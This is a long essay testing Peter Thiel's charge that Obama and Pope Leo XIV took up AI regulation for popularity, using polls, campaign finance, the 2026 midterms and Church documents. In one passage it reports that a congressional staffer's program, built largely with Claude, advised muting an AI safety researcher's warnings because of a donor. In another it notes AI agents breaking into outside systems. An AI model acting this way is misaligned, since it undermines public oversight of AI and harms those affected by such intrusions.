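Obama was talking about AI long before it became an election issue. His White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. His science office had held public workshops and asked for outside comments beforehand, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the American privacy group EPIC, quotes the White House report's conclusion that AI systems must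 be "governable" and "open, transparent, and understandable". The report did not propose a general AI law, and it recorded a consensus among the outside commenters that broad regulation of AI research would be unwise at that stage.

According to MIT News, Obama discussed AI that same month with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, for an issue of WIRED that Obama was guest-editing. He said government should use a light touch while a technology is young and get more involved as it matures. He also worried about what an algorithm built to maximise profits on the stock market could do to that market, which is close to the example he gave at Colgate ten years later.

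His economists followed in December with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). They expected AI to raise productivity and put some people out of work, with drivers and cashiers among the most exposed, but said they could not predict the size of either effect. They recommended investing in AI, training people for new kinds of work, and helping workers through the change. Obama remained both hopeful and worried after leaving office. *Why Barack Obama Is Worried About the Future of Work* (Kowitt, 2017) reported that he thought AI might help with problems as large as climate change but was concerned about its effect on employment.

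In 2023 Obama helped the Biden administration with its AI strategy. TheBlaze's *Biden enlisted Obama to help craft artificial intelligence strategy*, which relies on an NBC News report, says he spoke to companies and held video meetings with White House aides at Biden's request. This is some of the better evidence against Thiel's accusation, since advice doesn't win voters' approval while it stays private. It isn't conclusive, because aides to both men later told NBC about the work, presumably without objection from Obama.

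Hours after Biden signed the resulting executive order, Obama gave an interview to The Verge. He said his interest in AI dated from 2015 and 2016 and that he did not want to "put the genie back in the bottle" or be "anti-tech". He wanted the leading developers to disclose how they test their models for safety, and he wanted somebody independent to check the results. He compared such rules to those that require cars to have working brakes and keep salmonella out of food. He also conceded that governments can over-regulate and that people were right to suspect some AI companies of wanting rules to shut out competitors.

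Obama lists much the same dangers and benefits of AI now as he did in 2023. That year he told The Verge that somebody in a basement might use AI to develop a new smallpox variant, or that a hostile group might hack into critical infrastructure, and he repeated both fears at Colgate. He also hoped that AI would bring medical breakthroughs and individual tutoring for children in remote places. Both hopes appear again in the Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, an undated account of his conversations with young leaders in the foundation's programmes. If he were exploiting fears of AI, he would probably have stopped praising it by now.

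In April 2025, at Hamilton College in New York State, Obama focused on jobs. Black Enterprise's *Former President Barack Obama Weighs In On The Human Touch Vs. AI* quotes him as saying that AI could already code better than "60%, 70% of coders".

The foundation's account also contains evidence for Thiel's accusation. Obama said that people already suspected AI would take their jobs and affect how their children learn, but that "nobody's structuring the conversation in a trustworthy way". He called the coming economic changes "an opportunity to get ahead of public vague concerns". So he knows that people are uneasy about AI and sees their unease as an opportunity, though in context it is an opportunity to teach people what to ask of those in power.

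Obama's position changed over the decade. In 2016 his administration mainly wanted to invest in AI and prepare workers for it. By 2023 he wanted disclosure and independent testing, and by September 2026 he was calling for federal safety laws.

### How unpopular AI is

Americans grew more concerned about AI over the same period. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has repeatedly asked them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It was 50% in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). In that survey, 10% were more excited than concerned and 38% felt both equally.

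Thiel is broadly right that AI is unpopular in the United States. Five times as many Americans are mainly worried about it as are mainly excited, though almost four in ten have mixed feelings.

The dates fit Thiel's accusation against Obama less well, because Obama was discussing the risks of AI seven years before the jump in concern. He called for safety testing after the jump, as he might have if he were following the polls, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably changed his mind and the public's at about the same time. In The Verge interview he said that even developers had found AI "moving faster" than they had expected. He had also said in 2016 that government should do more as the technology matured, when he could not have known what the polls would look like in 2023.

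Pew's figures on worry about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so they don't explain why Obama's language became stronger after that. But they end before September 2026, when researchers were resigning from AI companies with public warnings and the subject was getting heavy news coverage. If worry rose sharply that month, Obama's remarks would fit Thiel's account somewhat better.

Republicans and Democrats worry about AI in roughly equal numbers. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, whereas in 2021 Republicans were clearly more worried. The parties differ more in their trust in regulation. In another 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, though part of that gap probably reflects who was president.

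More people support rules for AI than dislike the technology. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Rules were preferred by 80% to 9%, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The wording favored rules, since few people will say they are against safety, and "maintain" suggests that adequate rules already exist. Even allowing for that, many people who are not mainly worried about AI want the government to restrain it.

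This result strengthens Thiel's claim about incentives, because a politician who asks for AI rules has most voters of both parties on his side. But it also makes Obama's motive hard to infer from his position, which is the popular one. Someone who wanted to be as popular as possible would ask for rules without opposing AI, and so would someone who sincerely thought AI was useful and dangerous.

It is also unclear whether AI decides many votes. Axios judged in August 2026 that AI was not a top issue for most voters, apart from the link between data centres and electricity costs. The Associated Press found people in both parties alarmed about farmland, water and power bills near new data centres. These are complaints about having a large industrial site nearby, and a politician can satisfy them by blocking a building permit without making any AI model safer.

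An opportunist in September 2026 would therefore probably have started with electricity bills. In the published quotations from the fundraiser, Obama talks about safety, children and jobs but doesn't mention data centres. Because the transcript was only partial, this is modest evidence against the idea that he picked whatever would win the most votes.

### The cost of offending the industry

Thiel's account of the incentives leaves out campaign money. A politician who calls for strict AI rules may please voters but risks angering an industry that spends heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The group backs candidates in both parties who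 prefer light national rules to a variety of state laws.

Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Bores lost. In a Common Dreams opinion article, campaigners who want the party to fight the industry argued that Democrats should treat the defeat as "a rallying cry, not a cautionary tale". Many factors can decide one race, but the campaigners probably wrote this because others were treating the loss as a warning.

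On the other side, the AI developer Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Democrats who want rules can therefore find some support within the industry, but a politician who repeats a warning about AI may now please one company and annoy another.

The people writing the Democrats' AI policy had industry support. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, reported that members of the party's AI commission had received outsized help that seemed intended to shape the party's response. Shaw (2026), in *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech*, described Helen Milby, who raises money for the New Democrats, a centrist group in the House. She also advises the industry-backed Chamber of Progress and runs a nonprofit that connects technology executives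 with Congress. Goldstein and Shaw write for left-leaning outlets that are suspicious of corporate money. The donations gave the party a financial reason to go easy on AI, but they don't prove that anybody changed a policy.

A member of Jeffries's staff had built a program called Caucus Pulse, largely with Anthropic's Claude model, to analyse Democratic lawmakers' posts and draft lines for Jeffries. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), drawing on reporting by the Washington Sun, says that the program produced a memo in September after a former Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. The memo recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". It also advised Jeffries not to echo the researcher's concerns, because the company had donated to Democrats.

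Jeffries's office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material. He did speak about AI in public, saying on television on 13 September that lawmakers must "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Still, an automated adviser designed to serve Jeffries's political interests recommended caution about AI, when on Thiel's theory it should have recommended attack.

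### The November midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026, held about a month after Thiel spoke, partly tested his claim about incentives. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Mesa describes them as having "leaned on AI skepticism to win", which is roughly what Thiel's theory predicts.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. It expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well,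 and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

These two readings are compatible, because WilmerHale describes what candidates talked about and what Congress will do next, while Transformer also covers what moved voters. Candidates can all talk about a subject for fear of seeming indifferent to it, even if it wins very few of them a seat. When both parties make the same complaint, neither gains much advantage.

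The Democratic victory is also weak evidence that AI scepticism wins votes. The president's party has lost House seats in almost every midterm since the Second World War, so the Democrats could have expected gains without mentioning AI. A better test would compare candidates who campaigned on AI with similar candidates who didn't. The campaign groups' results are slightly better evidence, but such groups often choose races they already expect to win.

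Overall, the midterms suggest that calling for AI rules was politically safe and perhaps mildly helpful. If Thiel means that Obama took up the subject because it was popular, he needs stronger evidence than that. Obama cannot run for president again, so any benefit would go mainly to his party.

### Trump's change of tone

President Trump changed his public position on AI much faster than Obama did. In Ireland on 13 September, he was asked whether the industry should slow down, as the head of Anthropic had urged the day before. Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", Fortune reported. The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

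Three weeks later Trump sounded more concerned. On 4 October he created a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, after the election, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

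Trump mostly changed how seriously he treated the danger of AI, which was a smaller change than it looks from the headlines. He had already said in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI, and throughout the autumn he returned to the need to beat China.

If timing is evidence of opportunism, the case against Trump is stronger than the case against Obama. Trump went from "hoax" to a task force in under three weeks, with an election a month away, and rejected strong regulation again after the election. He may have had an innocent reason too, since a president can learn something from his advisers in three weeks, and he presumably heard the same public warnings as voters. But Thiel, who gave his second lecture the day after Trump announced the task force, singled out Obama and the pope.

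### Pandering and representation

Political scientists generally use "pandering" to describe a politician supporting a policy he believes is bad for the public because voters want it. If he agrees with the voters, he is simply representing them. By this definition, Thiel's charge holds only if Obama privately thinks AI doesn't need binding rules. Nothing Obama has said since 2016 suggests this, and his unpublicised work for Biden suggests the opposite.

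A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. Obama may always have believed in AI safeguards but chosen to speak up in September 2026 because the subject had become politically useful. AI was hardly a theme when he campaigned for Kamala Harris in 2024, although he had been worried about it for years. At the fundraiser he was openly giving electoral advice, and his office then released part of a private conversation to the press, evidently because he wanted the public to hear it.

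Politicians normally choose moments when people will listen. By September, as Reuters noted, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems and safety researchers were leaving their companies, so there was more to talk about than in 2024. Voters were worried about their jobs and their children. If the Democrats had gone into the election with nothing to say about this, Thiel's remark about having no ideas would have been fairer.

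The incentives that Thiel describes can still produce bad policy. A measure can be popular because it punishes a disliked industry, whether or not it makes anyone safer, and legislators who want credit for acting may not check whether it does. A moratorium on data centres might reduce local electricity bills but do nothing about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. People who favour AI rules should take this part of Thiel's complaint seriously, because a popular law that doesn't work could leave the public unwilling to try another.

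The Democrats will face a clearer test when they take control of Congress in January 2027. If they only wanted to benefit from AI's unpopularity, they could do so by holding televised hearings, and they would lose few donors. They would take a greater risk by writing a testing law and putting it to a vote, since the industry's campaign groups could punish them for it in 2028. Because Trump could veto the law, failing to enact one would be weak evidence about their motives, but they would have much less excuse for not writing one.

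## The charge against Pope Leo XIV and the Church's record on AI

Unlike Obama, Leo leads an institution that had published on AI for years before he took charge. Thiel claims that Leo needed a popular subject to distract people from the sexual abuse of children by clergy, and chose AI. If Thiel is right, one would expect Leo's interest in AI to look sudden, and would expect him to be reluctant to talk about abuse.

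### What Leo asks for in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed his encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Pope Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum* in response to the misery of factory workers. He rejected socialism and defended private property, but he also held that employers owed workers a living wage, that workers could form associations, and that the state had a duty to protect them. Later popes built a body of social teaching on that letter, so the Church's calls for binding rules on powerful industries are much older than AI.

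Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026) puts the new letter at 42,000 words in five chapters. That is roughly three times the length of *Rerum Novarum*.

Leo starts from the Catholic teaching that people have dignity because God made them in his image, whatever they can or can't do. This matters more as machines become more capable. If a person's worth depended on intelligence, a computer that reasons better than most people would seem to make them worth less. John Paul II similarly argued in 1981 that work exists for the sake of the worker, who develops as a person by doing it. On that view, a monthly government cheque would make up for only part of what people lose when they lose their jobs to AI.

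Leo also compares the present situation to the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people build the tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God stops them by confusing their language. Leo wants AI to be "disarmed" as well. He had used both images in his first week as pope, when he told journalists on 12 May 2025 that good communication could lead people out of a "Tower of Babel" of partisan languages. He asked them to disarm their words, meaning to rid them of prejudice and hatred, and mentioned AI in the same speech.

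For Leo, disarming therefore covers more than weapons. Applied to AI, it would presumably also cover the contest between companies and between countries to dominate with it. A speech he gave on 30 October 2026 supports this reading. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, was in the audience. His *Report from the Vatican* (2026) quotes Leo as warning against people who treat AI's development "merely as a race to be won".

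Leo's political requests are stronger than the word "guardrails" suggests. His encyclical called for robust regulation of AI and for the technology to slow down, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He has also called for stronger international oversight, which led Thiel to tell an audience in Aspen that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists", according to The News International's *Tech billionaire accuses Pope Leo XIV of aiding China on AI* (2026).

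These requests differ a good deal in difficulty. One country can pass a law that makes developers test their systems. International oversight requires several governments to agree on what to check and who may check it. A slowdown is harder still, because each developer has a reason to keep going while the others stop. Leo asked for a slowdown almost four months before the head of Anthropic did.

None of this means he opposes AI as such. In the October speech, he cited two passages of the encyclical for the view that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". Someone can reject one application of AI and still use the technology for others. A hospital, for example, could use AI to read scans but refuse to let it decide which patients get a bed.

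On the Lawfare podcast, Christopher Hale described the pope's position as a "middle road". He said Leo accepts that AI is inevitable and wants the Church to influence it profoundly, so that the human person stays at the centre. Hale once ran Catholic outreach for Obama and isn't a neutral judge, but the launch of the encyclical supports his description. Leo presented it at the Vatican beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which he would have had little reason to do if he wanted to exploit dislike of AI companies.

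### What the Church had done before Leo

The Vatican took up AI more than two and a half years before ChatGPT was released, when few people outside the field had strong feelings about it. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the pope's advisory body on bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' food agency and the Italian government. The signatories promised to respect six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The commitment was voluntary, but the Rome Call also encouraged new forms of regulation for riskier uses such as facial recognition.

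Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, asked Catholics in November 2020 to pray that progress in robotics and AI would serve humanity. His requests grew more specific after ChatGPT appeared. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he urged countries to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. That June he became the first pope to attend a summit of the G7, the group of large, rich democracies. He told the leaders there that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and asked them to ban autonomous weapons.

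Two Vatican departments followed in January 2025 with *Antiqua et Nova*, a long doctrinal note on the relation between human and artificial intelligence. They argued that AI should be seen as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial version of it. They welcomed AI's uses in medicine, farming and education, but worried about a few powerful companies controlling the main systems. They also took seriously the possibility that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival.

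Francis died that April, and AI was already a concern for the Church when Leo was elected in May. Fortune (2026) notes that the Church had become more assertive about technology in recent years and that Francis had often raised the moral regulation of AI.

The record is strong evidence against the claim that the Church took up AI because it was unpopular. The Rome Call came well before American worry about AI jumped in 2023, and it involved two of the companies that a popularity-seeking pope would have attacked. Francis's call for a treaty helps Leo's side less, because it came after that jump. Someone who looked only at the treaty call could reasonably suspect that the Vatican was following the public, but rising public worry can't easily explain an interest that the Vatican had already shown.

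### Leo's first year

Thiel's accusation is against Leo, though, and the Church's long interest in AI doesn't prove that its new leader shares it. Before his election, Leo, then Robert Prevost, had been a missionary and bishop in Peru and then the Vatican official in charge of appointing bishops. He had a degree in mathematics but was not known for talking about AI.

On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, Leo told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII and *Rerum Novarum*. He said the Church now had to respond to another industrial revolution and to developments in AI that posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". So he had tied his papacy to AI a year before the encyclical and about sixteen months before Thiel spoke in Nashville.

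Leo returned to the subject of AI in November 2025, when he spoke to a conference on the dignity of children in the age of AI, and again in December, when he urged another audience to "pause and reflect" on how the technology might affect the young. The encyclical followed in May. A letter of that length takes months of drafting and consultation, so Leo must have committed himself to the subject well before anyone could know how AI would figure in the news of 2026.

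This is good evidence against the charge that Leo took up AI late and opportunistically. It is weaker evidence that popularity had no influence on him, because AI was already unpopular in the United States when he was elected. Unlike Obama, Leo cannot point to remarks he made as a public figure before most people cared about AI. The better explanation for his concern is that he inherited it from the Church, which had been working on AI for at least five years when he took over. He also chose the name of a pope whose best-known letter was about industrial change.

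A sceptic could answer that Leo inherited many subjects, including war, migration and the climate, and chose AI for his first encyclical. The Associated Press called it unusual for a pope to launch his own encyclical in person, so he evidently wanted people to notice it, but drawing attention to a teaching is part of a pope's job. His audience is also worldwide, and most Catholics live in Latin America, Africa and Asia, where people often worry less about AI than Americans do. Pew's international survey in 2025 did, however, find Italians about as worried as Americans.

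Leo has also taken positions that divide American Catholics. He opposed the American and Israeli war in Iran, which led to a public exchange with Trump in April 2026, and criticised the administration's crackdown on migrants. These positions don't explain why he chose AI, but they make it harder to argue that he picks subjects for their popularity.

Leo's tone also counts against Thiel's accusation, because someone exploiting fear of AI would not want to calm it. On the flight home from France on 28 September, reporters asked Leo about catastrophic risks from AI. He said he was not in "panic mode" and told them, "I sleep at night", but he insisted that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. *Pope Leo says alarm over AI is not 'fake news'* (McLellan, 2026), published in the National Catholic Reporter, reports that he remained optimistic.

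### The claim about the abuse scandals

The accusation that Leo uses AI to hide the abuse of children is partly based on fact. Catholic clergy abused very large numbers of children over many decades, and bishops in many countries moved offenders to new parishes and kept quiet about the abuse. An independent commission estimated in 2021 that clergy had abused about 216,000 minors in France alone since 1950. Any pope elected in 2025 would have had a reason to want public attention on something else.

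Leo also had a personal reason. In March 2025, six weeks before his election, the Survivors Network of those Abused by Priests (SNAP), an American group, complained to the Vatican about how he had handled allegations in Chicago and Peru. In Peru, three sisters said that his diocese had not properly investigated two priests they accused of abusing them as girls. The diocese answered that he had met the women, opened a preliminary inquiry, encouraged them to go to the civil authorities and sent the results to Rome. Peruvian journalists who exposed abuse in the Sodalitium, a powerful Catholic society that Francis later dissolved, credited him with helping its victims.

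These complaints were in the newspapers the same week that Leo explained his name and spoke about AI. The timing is a coincidence, though it is the most suggestive one Thiel could have mentioned, and he doesn't mention it in the published passages. A new pope has to explain his name to the cardinals in his first days regardless of the news, and Leo's explanation fits what the Vatican had been doing since 2020.

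Leo has also addressed abuse. In June 2025, in a message about a play on the Sodalitium case, he called for a culture of prevention that tolerates no form of abuse. In July he appointed a new president of the Pontifical Commission for the Protection of Minors, the Vatican's advisory body on preventing abuse. In October he met leaders of Ending Clergy Abuse, an international coalition of survivors and activists who had been pressing for tougher Church law.

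Leo discussed the abuse scandals at some length in an interview with the journalist Elise Ann Allen, published in September 2025. He called abuse a real crisis that the Church had not solved, and said the great majority of people who make accusations are telling the truth. He also worried about falsely accused priests, and said the Church could not focus exclusively on abuse because it had a wider mission.

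Survivors had grounds to dislike that last remark, and it comes closer than any of Leo's other public statements to supporting Thiel's accusation. Leo does want the Church to be able to talk about matters other than abuse. But he said so openly, in an interview where he had answered questions about abuse, which is quite different from inventing a concern about AI to avoid those questions.

His actions fall well short of what survivors' groups want. SNAP and Ending Clergy Abuse have asked for a Church-wide zero-tolerance law that would permanently remove a priest from ministry after a single proven act of abuse. American bishops adopted a similar rule in 2002, but it does not apply everywhere. SNAP also wants an independent truth commission and compensation for victims. The groups mainly object that bishops still largely investigate themselves and one another.

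The Church's own experts share part of this criticism. In its second annual report, from October 2025, the Vatican's Commission for the Protection of Minors criticised Church leaders for often being slow to help victims and for telling them too little about what happened to their complaints and whether negligent bishops had been penalised. The report came out five months after Leo's election, and allowing its publication would again be odd during a campaign of distraction.

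The Church still has a serious problem with abuse, and Leo has a strong interest in AI, but no known evidence connects the two. Neither his stated reasons for focusing on AI nor the timing suggests that abuse played a part. Until some evidence appears, there is no good reason to believe the charge.

AI would also be a poor distraction, because it raises the subject of child protection. Offenders use it to make sexual images of minors, and chatbots can manipulate young users. The Vatican's interest in these dangers grew partly out of its response to abuse. In 2017 the Gregorian University in Rome, whose child protection centre had been set up in response to the abuse scandals, held a congress on children's dignity in the digital world, and Francis addressed the participants. When Leo speaks about AI and children, as he did twice in late 2025, he invites comparison with the Church's own record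 on protecting children, which Thiel thinks he wants to avoid.

A fairer complaint about the Church is hypocrisy. The Vatican asks AI developers for transparency and responsibility, and its recent popes have not been satisfied with the industry's voluntary promises. Abuse survivors likewise demand that the Church accept outside investigators, publish findings, and penalize the people in charge. In both cases, the reason is that institutions that police themselves tend to protect themselves. Leo might well be more convincing about AI companies if bishops had to accept similar checks. But this hypocrisy would only show that the Church should follow its own advice.

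### What Thiel said about Leo in 2025

Thiel disliked Leo's influence well before the encyclical. The evidence comes from the San Francisco lectures of autumn 2025. The most dramatic account, which calls for some caution, is Hale (2025), *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, a post in the newsletter Letters from Leo. Hale reported that Thiel had named Leo as a possible manifestation of the Antichrist and had urged Vance, who is a Catholic, to pray for the pope but ignore his advice on moral questions.

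The claim about Vance has some independent support. Reason quoted Thiel's worry that Vance was "too close to the Pope", and The Guardian, which published long extracts from the lectures in October 2025, reported that Thiel hoped Vance and the pope would quarrel more and had repeatedly told Vance about his concern. This confirms that Thiel encouraged Vance to keep his distance. "Ignore the pope on moral questions" is Hale's own summary, and it sounds broader than a warning about a politician taking direction from Rome.

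The claim about the Antichrist is shakier. Hale's post switches between two different accusations, that Leo is a "tool" of the Antichrist and that he is the Antichrist. Thiel may have implied that Leo was among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" whom The Washington Post reported on, but without a full quotation it would be unsafe to repeat that Thiel called the pope the Antichrist.

Thiel's advice to Vance carries more weight because of their ties. Hale reports in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* (2026) that Thiel employed Vance at his investment firm and gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign, and that Vance credits Thiel with helping him return to his faith. Thiel made the latest of his attacks on Leo in Berlin on 24 September 2026. Vance had not responded to any of them when Hale wrote the next day.

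Thiel's explanations of Leo have changed a good deal. The Advocate's *'Agent of chaos' Peter Thiel is lecturing on the Antichrist*, written during Thiel's visit to Rome in March, reports that he had attacked Leo as a "woke American pope". By the summer he was claiming that Leo worked for the Chinese Communists, and in Berlin, according to Hale, he described Leo as their useful idiot. Within two weeks, he told his Nashville audience that Leo wanted popularity and a distraction from scandal.

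Some of these explanations are compatible, since a vain man can also be useful to a foreign government. But a useful idiot generally believes in the cause that others exploit, whereas the Leo described in the Nashville lectures picked his cause because it was politically convenient. Since Thiel gave no evidence for the new motive, the changes suggest that he first concluded that Leo was wrong about AI and then looked for reasons why Leo would say such things. Thiel's earlier hostility doesn't refute the accusation.

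### Better arguments against the encyclical

David Sacks objected to Leo's position by warning about the power that rules of this kind would give governments, an argument that does not depend on Leo's motives. Sacks is a technology investor who worked with Thiel at PayPal and joined the Trump administration in 2025 as its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

This worry is serious because a government that decides which AI models a company may release can also put pressure on the company over what the models tell people. If most citizens get their news and advice from a handful of AI systems, officials with power over those systems could control information more than any newspaper censor could. The objection resembles Thiel's fear of a world state, but it applies to an ordinary national government and doesn't depend on an interpretation of Revelation.

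One reply is that without rules, this power would belong to the few companies that own the leading AI systems. They would decide what those systems do, and voters can't remove their executives. *Antiqua et Nova* had already raised this concern about concentrated private control. A second reply is that laws can restrain governments too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. Leaving AI unregulated would not protect citizens from state surveillance, because a government can buy or build the tools whether or not it has passed a safety law.

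Neither reply entirely removes Sacks's worry, which depends on how a law is written. "Robust regulation" could mean either a narrow duty to test dangerous models or a broad licence for officials to approve what they like. The principle of subsidiarity in Catholic social teaching would help here. It holds that a higher authority should not take over what a lower one can do well. Applied to AI, it would leave most decisions to families, schools, firms and local governments, and reserve central rules for dangers they can't handle.

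Thiel fears a "one world government", but popes were calling for political authority at the world level long before AI. John XXIII did so in 1963, and Benedict XVI wrote in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) of an urgent need for "a true world political authority", limited by law and by subsidiarity. Thiel and Wolfe treat Benedict as an ally in their second essay. If papal support for international authority is a warning sign, Thiel should be at least as troubled by Benedict as by Leo.

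Leo's request for a slowdown faces a different objection, which follows from Thiel's stagnation thesis. Slower AI could mean slower medical research, and patients could lose years that a new drug would have given them. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the faster path is and on what people do with the extra time. A delay may be worthwhile if developers use it to find faults that would have caused a disaster, but if they merely wait, it harms patients without making anyone safer. Leo can't settle that question by appealing to human dignity, because dignity is a reason both to protect people from a dangerous machine and to cure them sooner.

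### Replies from Rome

A few hours before Thiel's first Nashville lecture, Leo rejected the general idea that people raise the alarm about AI for gain. Trump had already described efforts to limit the technology as a conspiracy by his opponents. Asked on the plane what the United States and China should do, Leo said he did not think the concerns were "fake news" that people spread for "financial" or "some other kind of benefit". His remark closely fits Thiel's accusation, although it came too early to be a reply to the lecture.

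Tuddenham reports no Vatican response to the Nashville remarks themselves. Silence would not be surprising, since a formal denial would have drawn more press coverage to the claim about abuse. It would not amount to an admission, or prove that the Vatican found the charge too silly to answer.

Catholic commentators have been less restrained about Thiel's campaign. In *Thiel vuole fare l'antipapa?*, an Italian commentary from 30 September 2026, Francesco Sisci called Thiel a cultural provocateur who has no real interest in a discussion with the Church and stirs up controversy because the publicity is useful to him. Thiel makes the same kind of accusation against Leo, and both accusations need the same kind of evidence. Thiel plainly gets attention from attacking a pope, but he has been giving versions of his argument since 2019, when far fewer people were listening.

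## Thiel's claim that the pope's call for AI rules helps China

Thiel twice complained that Leo's call for AI rules helps China before accusing him, in Nashville, of opportunism. The China claim is easier to test because it doesn't depend on the pope's motives.

### Aspen and Berlin

Thiel made the claim on 30 June 2026 at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, on a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Two days later, Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, for CNN, that Thiel had accused Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". According to the National Catholic Reporter, Thiel reasoned that Leo's encyclical might influence American policymakers but Chinese leaders would probably ignore it, so it could slow only the American side of the AI race. Thiel concluded that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists", and the audience laughed.

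Fukuyama defended democratic institutions, according to CNN Chile's *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV de actuar como “agente comunista chino”* (2026). Thiel replied that politics had gone crazy because technology had stagnated. He also called the European Union "a bad AI", a bureaucratic system that turns its citizens into extras in a video game.

Nobody officially recorded the panel, though reporters could take notes, according to a CNN report quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *JD Vance’s puppet master having a very normal one* (2026). A better guide to Thiel's exact words is the second occasion, an interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer, for Döpfner's podcast. It came out on Thursday 24 September, the day Axel Springer gave Thiel its annual award in Berlin. The quotations of Thiel's attack on the pope come from the podcast, not from his appearance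 on stage that evening.

*Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Thiel as saying, "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope." People in the United States might, he said, so "in effect" the encyclical "was working for the Communist party". He added that he was not calling Leo an agent, but that the pope was "at least acting as a useful idiot for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). Hale notes that Thiel paused to admit that "maybe it was too harsh" before making the remark.

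In both places Thiel was talking about the effect of Leo's words. "Inadvertently" and "in effect" rule out a plot, and in Berlin he denied that he meant one. Headlines about a pope working for the communists tend to omit this qualification. Thiel has little reason to complain, since he chose the phrase, and "useful idiot" is a Cold War insult for someone the communists have fooled. But Leo's words could help China without any secret meeting or hidden loyalty, so pointing out that he has neither doesn't answer Thiel.

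Talking only about effects also covers far too many people. An American official who refuses a visa to a gifted Chinese engineer, or a homeowner who blocks a data centre because of the noise, may help Chinese AI more than any encyclical does. Few people would say that either works for Beijing.

### What the argument needs

Thiel's argument has three premises:

1. Leo's call for rules can slow AI development in the United States.
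2. It will not slow AI development in China.
3. Losing ground to China would do more damage than the harms that the rules would prevent.

If Leo's call slows AI development in America but not in China, it helps China in the race, but that alone doesn't make the call a mistake. A country that bans child labour gives some advantage to competitors that allow it, and most people still think the ban is worth it. To show that Leo should have kept quiet, Thiel needs to show that helping China would do more harm than the call would prevent, and in the published remarks he assumes this without arguing for it. Hale observes that in the Berlin interview Thiel never disputed a sentence of the encyclical.

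### Whether a pope can slow American AI

Thiel claimed only that there was "a chance" Americans would listen to the pope. That is hard to deny, because about a fifth of American adults are Catholic, and so is the vice president.

Popes have rarely changed American policy on matters of national power. John Paul II sent a cardinal to Washington in March 2003 to argue against invading Iraq, and the invasion began about two weeks later. Leo's opposition to the war in Iran did not stop it either. John Paul did persuade the governor of Missouri to spare a condemned man in 1999, but the governor could do that alone, whereas a federal AI law needs Congress and the president.

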